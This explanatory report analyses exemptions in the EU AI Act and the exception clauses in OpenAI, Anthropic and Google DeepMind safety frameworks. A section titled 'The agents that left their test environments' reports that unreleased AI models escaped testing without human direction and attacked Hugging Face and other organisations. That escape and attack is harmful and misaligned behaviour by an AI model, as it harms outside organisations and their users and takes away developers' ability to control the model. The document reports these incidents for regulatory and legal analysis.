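The EU's data-protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected to the change in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They warned that it would make providers less accountable and encourage them to claim the exemption when they were not entitled to it. Digital-rights groups similarly objected that companies could exempt themselves from the Act's main duties without the public finding out.

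The European Parliament and Council kept the duties to document and register an exempted system (Articles 6(4) and 49(2)), but shortened the list of what a provider must enter in the database (Section B of Annex VIII). In explaining the amending regulation, they call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They also wanted to reduce costs, and thought that asking for less information would strike a better balance without undermining protection.

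The table compares the old list, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, with the current list in the European Commission's online text of *Annex VIII*. The last column covers police, migration, asylum and border systems, which go into a non-public section of the database.

| Point | Information | Since July 2026 | Police, migration and border systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Contact details of the provider and of anyone acting for it | Kept | Required |
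| 4 | Trade name and other identifying references | Kept | Required |
| 5 | Intended purpose | Kept | Required |
| 6 | Which of the four conditions the provider relies on | Kept | Not required |
| 7 | Short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk | Removed | Never required |
| 8 | Whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Kept | Required |
| 9 | EU countries where the system is available | Removed | Removed, though Article 49 still refers to it |

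Removing the summary saves very little work, because it only condensed a written assessment that the provider must have anyway. Removing the list of countries may save more, because providers must keep their entries up to date and would have had to amend them whenever they entered a new national market. The legislators gave no figure for either saving when they explained the change.

The public loses more than the authorities, who can still demand the full assessment. A journalist or a rejected job applicant can see only which condition the provider relies on, such as the narrow-procedural-task condition. The two-sentence reasons from the US Department of Health and Human Services showed that even a short reason is useful, because outsiders can compare it with earlier descriptions of the same tool.

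Authorities mainly lose the list of countries where each system is on sale. A Portuguese regulator searching the database for exempted hiring tools can no longer see which ones are on sale in Portugal. It can ask the providers, but that takes time, and a regulator with few staff may not do it.

The summaries could also have given the Commission evidence about whether the four conditions are working. It must delete any of them if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that this is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection. If hundreds of providers had given weak reasons for calling their tools preparatory, for instance, the Commission could have seen this in the database. It will now have to gather such evidence from national authorities or its own inquiries.

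There are two arguments for the compromise. The public will still be able to learn that an exempted system exists, who makes it and what it is for, which the Commission's proposal would not have guaranteed. The summaries might also have been uninformative, since a provider could have met the requirement by repeating the wording of the condition. The legislators could have asked for a more specific summary, but this would have worked against their aim of cutting costs.

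Providers of police and migration systems have never had to register which condition they rely on or why. Their entries are in a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even a regulator with access must request the provider's assessment to learn why it exempted a border tool. US agencies also dispute the high-impact label most often for these uses.

Providers of high-risk AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that manage the water supply, must list them in a national register. If a provider declares such a system not high-risk, it must register the system in the EU database instead, because the rule for exempted systems makes no exception for critical infrastructure. The legislators may not have intended this, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database tells providers of critical infrastructure systems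 to register nationally, without distinguishing exempted systems from the rest.

### Before the rules apply

The EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems partly because technical standards were missing, according to the European Parliament research service's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Companies can use these standards to show that a high-risk system complies with the Act. Only one had appeared by October.

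The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Article 6 but not the part that contains Article 49. Read literally, the Act has therefore required providers to register exempted systems since August 2026. But a provider has to register only if it has concluded under Article 6(3) that its system is not high-risk, and that provision does not apply until December 2027. The sensible reading is that the duty to register also starts then.

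When the legislators explained why they had shortened the database entries, they also gave no estimate of how many systems would use the exemption. The best-known official figure comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which assumed that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. That figure doesn't estimate use of the exemption, because the proposal had no exemption for listed systems at that time.

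Once the rules apply, the database should show how many systems are exempted and which conditions providers rely on, but the count will be incomplete. High-risk systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date, so their providers have no reason to claim the exemption until they make such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A company whose hiring tool might not qualify for the exemption can delay the question by launching the tool before December 2027 and leaving its design largely unchanged.

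## Which other EU exemptions need the regulator's agreement?

Two other exemptions in the AI Act need a regulator's agreement. A national authority can let a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity check is finished, and the European Commission decides whether to exempt a very large model from the presumption that it poses a systemic risk. No provider is publicly known to have contested that presumption. Under a similar law, the Digital Markets Act, the Commission accepted companies' arguments for at least ten services in 2023 and 2024. The AI Act also has two limits that companies apply themselves, as they do the Article 6(3) exemption. These are an exclusion for research and testing before launch, and a definition of "safety component" that depends largely on the purpose a provider states.

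### Research and testing before launch

Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended AI Act contains two research exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes AI that someone develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company can rely on either exclusion without applying for it, writing down its reasons or registering anything.

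The exclusions may protect companies better than academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that scientists can become subject to the Act by publishing a model or code alongside a paper on a public platform such as GitHub. If so, a university group that shares a small model could have legal duties, while a company that tests a far more powerful one in private has none. Article 2(12) reduces this disparity by exempting many free and open-source systems.

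According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, "real-world conditions" refers only to temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and an authority's prior approval. A hospital trial of a diagnostic tool would fit. The legislators do not seem to have considered tests that accidentally extend beyond the laboratory.

### The agents that left their test environments

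In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". A company that considers its testing excluded from the Act has no reason under the Act to report it.

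Lawyers and officials disagree about whether the exclusion covers these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it plainly does. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an escaped agent was put into service. The Act's definitions support him. A company places a model on the market by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. It puts a system into service by supplying it for first use, or using it itself in the EU, "for its intended purpose". Nobody supplied these models to Hugging Face, and attacking the platform was not their intended purpose.

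The Commission has offered two replies. It told the news service MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model, including such testing, might count as placing the model on the market. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) already give the example of a model used in internal processes that are essential to a product or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A safety test does not easily fit this example, because the company isn't using the model to provide anything or to make decisions about anyone.

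The other reply depends on the consequences. A Commission official said anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and that the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU. This distinction is sensible, but it is not in the text of Article 2(8).

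The Commission may have a better argument in its guidelines, which start a model's "lifecycle" at the main training run and require providers of the most capable models to assess risks throughout it. The duty to notify the Commission about such a model can arise before training ends, so at least one part of the Act applies to models still in development. However, a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market, so the argument is strongest if the company later releases the model that escaped.

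Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's plan to assess incidents case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the legislators need to update the Act if the exclusion covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argues that nobody can read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

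The Commission began with informal talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported the talks on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, and MLex reported another incident, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

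*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, for which the Commission could fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic, the EU's courts may have to decide how far the exclusion extends.

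### When software is a safety component

AI built into a product such as a lift or an industrial machine can be high-risk if it is a safety component of that product. Annex III also lists safety components of critical infrastructure. In July 2026 the legislators clarified that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider determines that purpose. The European Parliament and Council explain that systems intended solely for user assistance, better performance, efficiency, automation or convenience have no safety function.

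A provider cannot escape the category just by describing the purpose differently, because the second part of the definition covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Suppose a manufacturer sells software that plans a factory robot's movements and says its purpose is faster production. Speeding up production is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if an error could swing the robot's arm into a worker. A program that only reorders the robot's jobs to save electricity would probably be outside both parts of the definition.

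The explanatory recital lists automation as a purpose unrelated to safety and does not repeat the second part, so a provider might wrongly rely on the recital alone. A recital cannot override an article of the law, but the provider makes this judgement itself and, unlike a provider using the Article 6(3) exemption, does not have to register the result.

Legislators also created an exemption for AI in regulated products, which companies cannot apply to themselves. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit where product-safety laws already protect people at least as well.

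### Permission to start before the conformity check

The provider of a high-risk system must normally complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before selling it. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority can allow a specific system onto the market or into service in its own country while the assessment is still under way. The authority can do this only in response to a justified request and for exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets.

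The Article 46 exemption resembles the time extensions that OMB gave US agencies in 2024 more than it resembles a waiver, because the provider must still finish the assessment without undue delay. The authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, so the safeguards still apply.

For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the ordinary conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. A company that asks for permission under Article 46 could therefore face more outside scrutiny than one that follows the normal procedure. Most companies would do better to finish their own assessment quickly.

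The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about each permission. If none of them objects within 15 days, the permission stands. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the permission is unlawful or unfounded, the Commission consults the country and the companies concerned and then decides. The authority must withdraw a permission that the Commission finds unjustified.

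Police and civil protection authorities may use a system before getting permission if they have an urgent and exceptional reason of public security, or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission during or after the use, without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard everything it produced.

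Discarding the results does not undo what officers have already done with them. Suppose the police receive a bomb threat, use an unassessed tool to rank suspects and detain the man it ranks first. If the authority refuses permission two days later, the police must delete the ranking, but the man has spent two days in custody. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days for the police to request permission.

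Because the duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet, there is no record of how authorities use this power for them.

### The presumption of systemic risk

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Act gives providers of the most capable ones extra duties, including evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from cyberattacks. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs in this group, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

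A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the threshold. A company can calculate this before training starts, so it has much less room for argument than a US agency deciding whether an output is "a principal basis" for a decision.

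The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so a notification may be due before the model exists. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model anyway.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The provider must supply the evidence, as the law firm Orrick also notes in its summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The main way to rebut the presumption is to show, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model cannot match the most advanced models. The Commission also recommends including details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

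Safeguards do not help the provider's case because, in the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses a systemic risk, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. For the same reason, adding a human reviewer does not qualify a provider for the Article 6(3) exemption.

The comparison with "the most advanced models" also changes over time. As those models improve, a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations should fall further behind them, and its provider should find the presumption easier to rebut. The Commission can raise the threshold to avoid handling many such cases individually.

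The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model qualified. A provider of a large model therefore can't delay its duties by submitting a weak argument, but a provider with a good argument must also comply until the Commission agrees. The guidelines set no deadline for that decision. Under Article 6(3), by contrast, a provider can sell a listed system without the high-risk safeguards until an authority objects.

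Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and hear its views. If the Commission accepts the arguments, it can still reverse its decision later or designate the model on other grounds, and the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

A provider can ask for reassessment if the Commission designated its model because the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can ask after six months if it gives "objective, detailed and new reasons", and again six months after each refusal. The guidelines describe no such right for a provider that tried to rebut the compute presumption and failed, though that provider could still challenge the rejection in the EU's General Court.

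A failed rebuttal could easily stay private. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not show which companies' arguments the Commission rejected. There may also have been few attempts, because a company that advertises its new model as one of the best in the world would find it hard to argue otherwise to the Commission.

### What the Digital Markets Act shows

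The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a 2022 EU law that places duties on "gatekeepers", large online platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. A company must notify the Commission when one of its services reaches certain thresholds. It may argue that the service is "exceptionally" not a gateway of this kind, and the Commission then decides whether to accept that argument.

The General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) lists the thresholds. The company must have yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offer the service in at least three member states. The service must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. If the service has met those user numbers in each of the last three years, the DMA presumes that the company's position is entrenched.

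In its decisions of 2023 and 2024, the Commission ruled on these services, all of which had met the thresholds:

| Service | Decision | Full investigation first? |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's web browser | Rebuttal accepted, September 2023 | No |
| TikTok | Rebuttal rejected, September 2023 | No |
| Apple's iMessage; Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service | Rebuttal accepted, February 2024 | Yes |
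| TikTok Ads, X Ads | Rebuttal accepted, May 2024 | No |
| X (social network) | Rebuttal accepted, October 2024 | Yes |

The Commission therefore does accept some rebuttals when it has the power to refuse them. It accepted the one that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, made for TikTok's advertising service, but rejected the one for TikTok itself. Companies choose which services to contest, and presumably choose those with the best prospects, so the ten acceptances do not show that a typical rebuttal would succeed.

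The evidence also differs. A platform can show the Commission several years of user figures, whereas an AI company that notifies before training has only forecasts of its model's capabilities. A gatekeeper has six months after its designation to comply, while an AI provider's duties apply even while the Commission is still deciding. The DMA record is therefore a better guide to how the Commission judges arguments than to how often AI companies will make them.

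TikTok's case shows how much evidence the Commission expects. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, nearly three times the minimum, and ByteDance did not dispute in court that the service met the thresholds. ByteDance argued, among other things, that its market value came mainly from China and that its EU turnover was low. The Commission rejected its arguments nine weeks after the notification, without a full investigation. ByteDance sued, and the General Court refused to suspend the decision while the case continued.

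Under the DMA, the Commission may reject arguments without an investigation if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*, a law firm's summary, reports that ByteDance argued in court that the Commission demanded too much by asking for "convincing" evidence. The court dismissed the case in July 2024. It held that a company must show with a high degree of plausibility that the presumption is in doubt, though it may use arguments that are not expressed in figures. *TikTok remains accountable under the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*, by the law firm Noerr, adds that the court found some errors in the Commission's assessment but thought they did not affect the outcome.

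In June 2026 the General Court annulled the Commission's designation of Meta's Marketplace but upheld its designations of Facebook and Messenger, according to DeBandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation*.

The TikTok ruling matters for AI because the Commission's guidelines use the same test, which is whether an AI provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Article 52 of the AI Act requires only that the arguments be "sufficiently substantiated" and does not contain the word "manifestly". In the DMA, the test separates claims that the Commission can reject at once from those that may deserve an investigation. The AI Act has no separate investigation stage, so the Commission plans to use this screening test for its final decision.

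ByteDance has appealed to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. At the hearing in May 2026, it argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). It also told the judges that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok's users use several other platforms, so businesses can reach them elsewhere. The Commission answered that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). Courthouse News reported that an adviser to the court, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, was due to give a non-binding opinion on 15 October, before the judgment. If ByteDance wins on the standard of proof, AI companies could argue that the Commission should lower it for them too.

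## What exceptions do AI companies write into their safety frameworks?

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. From October 2024, however, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. It now commits to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on where its competitors stand. OpenAI and Anthropic judge for themselves whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and they can rewrite their frameworks, as can Google DeepMind.

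### How a threshold works as a presumption

A company presumes that a model needs stronger safeguards once it reaches a capability threshold. The company can avoid adding them by finding that the model is below the threshold, which resembles a not-high-risk determination, or that existing safeguards are good enough. A competitor clause is closer to a waiver, because the company concedes that the model is dangerous and relaxes a safeguard anyway.

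OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, describes what each requires. A model with High biological or chemical capability needs security controls and, before release, safeguards against misuse. A model with High capability to improve AI itself needs only the security controls. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and instead undertook to "halt further development" until it had specified them. This rule is strict, but OpenAI itself sets the standard it must meet to resume development.

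The strength of the presumption depends on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required it to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the thresholds, so doubt counted in favour of safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" Critical capabilities in its Astra model.

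Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, mostly treats a threshold as not met when there is doubt. The threshold for automated AI research is met "if we determine" that AI could replace the company's researchers or has dramatically sped up AI progress. The previous policy instead required Anthropic to rule out its research threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before replacing that policy, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

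### If a competitor releases a model without safeguards

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. If another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed
- it must judge that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm
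- it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's

OpenAI uses its usual procedure to judge whether the conditions for an adjustment are met. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board's safety committee can reverse the decision. The public learns that OpenAI has made an adjustment, but no outsider has to confirm that the conditions are met.

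The last condition sets a low minimum, because if the competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. The condition on overall risk therefore provides most of the restraint, but OpenAI estimates that risk itself and gives no figure for "meaningfully". Several small adjustments could each pass that test and still add up to a large one.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Dropping that limit was a smaller change than it sounds, because OpenAI used to rate a model after accounting for its safeguards. It now rates the capability first, then asks whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, so a model rated High today might have been rated medium under the old method. The competitor clause, however, had no equivalent in the old framework.

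Google DeepMind had published a broader condition two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not say what it would have to prove or announce before relying on this condition.

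### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic kept this commitment in version 2.0, which required it to upgrade its safeguards when a model reached a threshold, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. But a footnote in that version allowed an exception if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk itself.

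In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework ended the company's general promise to pause. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt itself and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's own plans and the industry recommendations are similar for the lowest threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but they differ widely for automated AI research. For that threshold, the industry recommendation would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. That level is meant to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious research projects on security, log all critical development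 work, and test its models' behaviour systematically. A company could complete that plan and still be unable to protect its model from a hostile state.

Anthropic still commits itself to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

1. It has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
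2. It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, although that is the situation in which people worry most about safety. The second commitment also depends on every competitor meeting the standard. If each of four competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting it, all four would do so only about 41 percent of the time. Anthropic would also need them to disclose enough about their safeguards to know that they had met it.

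OpenAI and Anthropic treat missing information in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its safeguards as they are if it cannot confirm what a competitor has done, while Anthropic has no duty to delay if it cannot establish what its competitors are doing. Anthropic concedes that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to tell whether one of the situations in its framework applies. OpenAI's clause is better drafted on this point.

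After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added a statement in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and that it would "strongly consider" one in other cases. Any company is free to pause its own work, so the statement contains no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

### Counting only the added risk

A company can measure a model's risk in absolute terms or count only the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to existing danger. Suppose existing AI systems create a 5 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and a new model would raise it to 5.2 percent. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, which may seem acceptable. If five companies each add that much, the yearly chance rises to 6 percent.

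Anthropic allows itself to use this argument under certain conditions. If it thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk, and it justifies going ahead "based partly on" marginal risk, it must also discuss in its Risk Report, the assessment it publishes every three to six months, how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

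When marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees set up to keep the company to its public mission. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, can approve it on their own. These two would normally be the first to judge whether marginal risk played a major role or only a partial one, so they help decide whether the rule limiting their own power applies.

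The companies also build marginal risk into some of their thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers a model that gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is similarly defined relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

If OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was available that year, instead of on a fixed date, every release would raise the baseline for the next, and a series of small steps could bring very dangerous models to market without any of them crossing the threshold. Fixed dates prevent this when a company assesses capabilities, but not when Anthropic justifies a release by pointing to its competitors' current models or when OpenAI invokes its competitor clause.

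*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks. Meta's 2025 framework, one of the twelve, came closer to a moving baseline because it based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model does not uniquely enable anything that a rival's model already makes possible, so after one careless release, all later models that enable the same scenario could be exempt.

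### Who decides whether a threshold has been reached

Some thresholds leave a great deal to judgement. For its automated-research threshold, Anthropic asks whether it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, and whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If models would normally become 9 times as powerful in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to become 81 times as powerful. The company must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, forecast the coming year's progress, and separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computers.

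Experts with the same data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR studied confidential material from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the automated R&D threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had determined, based on what it expected from future models, that the threshold was met.

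Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company goes ahead. They must then promptly inform the board and the Trust. The officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, so one employee can help write a rule, decide what it means and approve a release under it. Staff who think the company has broken the policy can raise this anonymously, including with an executive who does not report to the officer.

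Anthropic publishes its reasons in the Risk Report, including why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The company can redact trade secrets and dangerous details but must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees see the full text.

Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic finds that no model crosses the threshold, it therefore doesn't have to let outsiders check that finding. However, the Trust has been able to demand a review of any report since April 2026, and METR carried out its review while Anthropic still considered the threshold unmet.

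OpenAI mainly has to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, redacted where it thinks necessary. Employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. According to the critique cited above, the framework does not detail the capability tests, which leaves OpenAI free to choose them and to decide what counts as passing.

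Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026, adding a section on governance and raising the security standard for models that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers it an improvement overall but calls the governance section "thin" and finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. On its website, Google DeepMind promises to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", and where no law requires it, the company decides what is appropriate.

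### Rewriting the framework

A company can change a rule it finds inconvenient. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

A decision that relies heavily on marginal risk needs the Trust's approval. But Anthropic's board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, and an amendment could remove the approval requirement.

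Anthropic's amendments have not all favoured the company, as its own changelog shows.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a written case that a model is far from the thresholds; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three | Mostly wider |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Wider |
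| 3.0, February 2026 | Ended the general promise to pause; introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals | Wider on safeguards, narrower on disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Narrower |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Clarified the automated-research threshold; required disclosure of redactions; showed full reports to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance | Mixed |

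Anthropic's July clarification of its research threshold excludes some cases in which AI greatly speeds up progress. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to a threefold improvement a year without AI tools, and those tools bring it back to ninefold. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the overall pace has not increased and might simply continue. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but it also means that AI could be responsible for most of the progress at the company without triggering the safeguards. Anthropic explained the change in the changelog and in its *Risk Report* (2026), and version 3.4 was still current on 2 December.

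OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to its framework after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, the same process it uses for its other decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Under the previous framework, a model would be rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a detailed critique, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". The change removed the persuasion threshold, so OpenAI no longer had to argue that a particular model was below it.

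Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI began the next rewrite of its safety framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early test results for Astra. According to Constantin, most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, because the risks of training and testing models internally were growing.

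OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, but it has announced new rules in separate posts. In August it made monitoring compulsory for certain training runs. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any such run at the frontier continues, and that it was working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties, which can define catastrophic risk differently. These additions mostly tighten OpenAI's rules, but anyone checking whether the company has followed them must consult several documents.

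### Should a competitor's conduct matter?

Anthropic defends its 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the total risk could be higher than if nobody had paused, because the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

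The argument works best for misuse of models that anyone can buy. If four companies sell equally capable models and one withdraws, a criminal can easily switch to another, so the withdrawal prevents few crimes. The argument works less well for dangers inside a company. When a model escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, the harm comes from that company's own model and weak controls. A competitor's carelessness does not make such an escape any less likely or harmful. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's commitments to delay distinguish between the two kinds.

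The companies' other reason is that they wrote their early rules before they knew enough. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one set of tests three days late because staff were improving them. It had also promised a sixfold safety margin in scale between its models and the next threshold, which nobody could measure with confidence. It has since concluded that fixed lists of controls for future models are "overly rigid". These are good reasons to correct details, but they do not explain why a company should stop promising to pause when its safeguards are inadequate. A company could keep that promise while improving how it measures adequacy.

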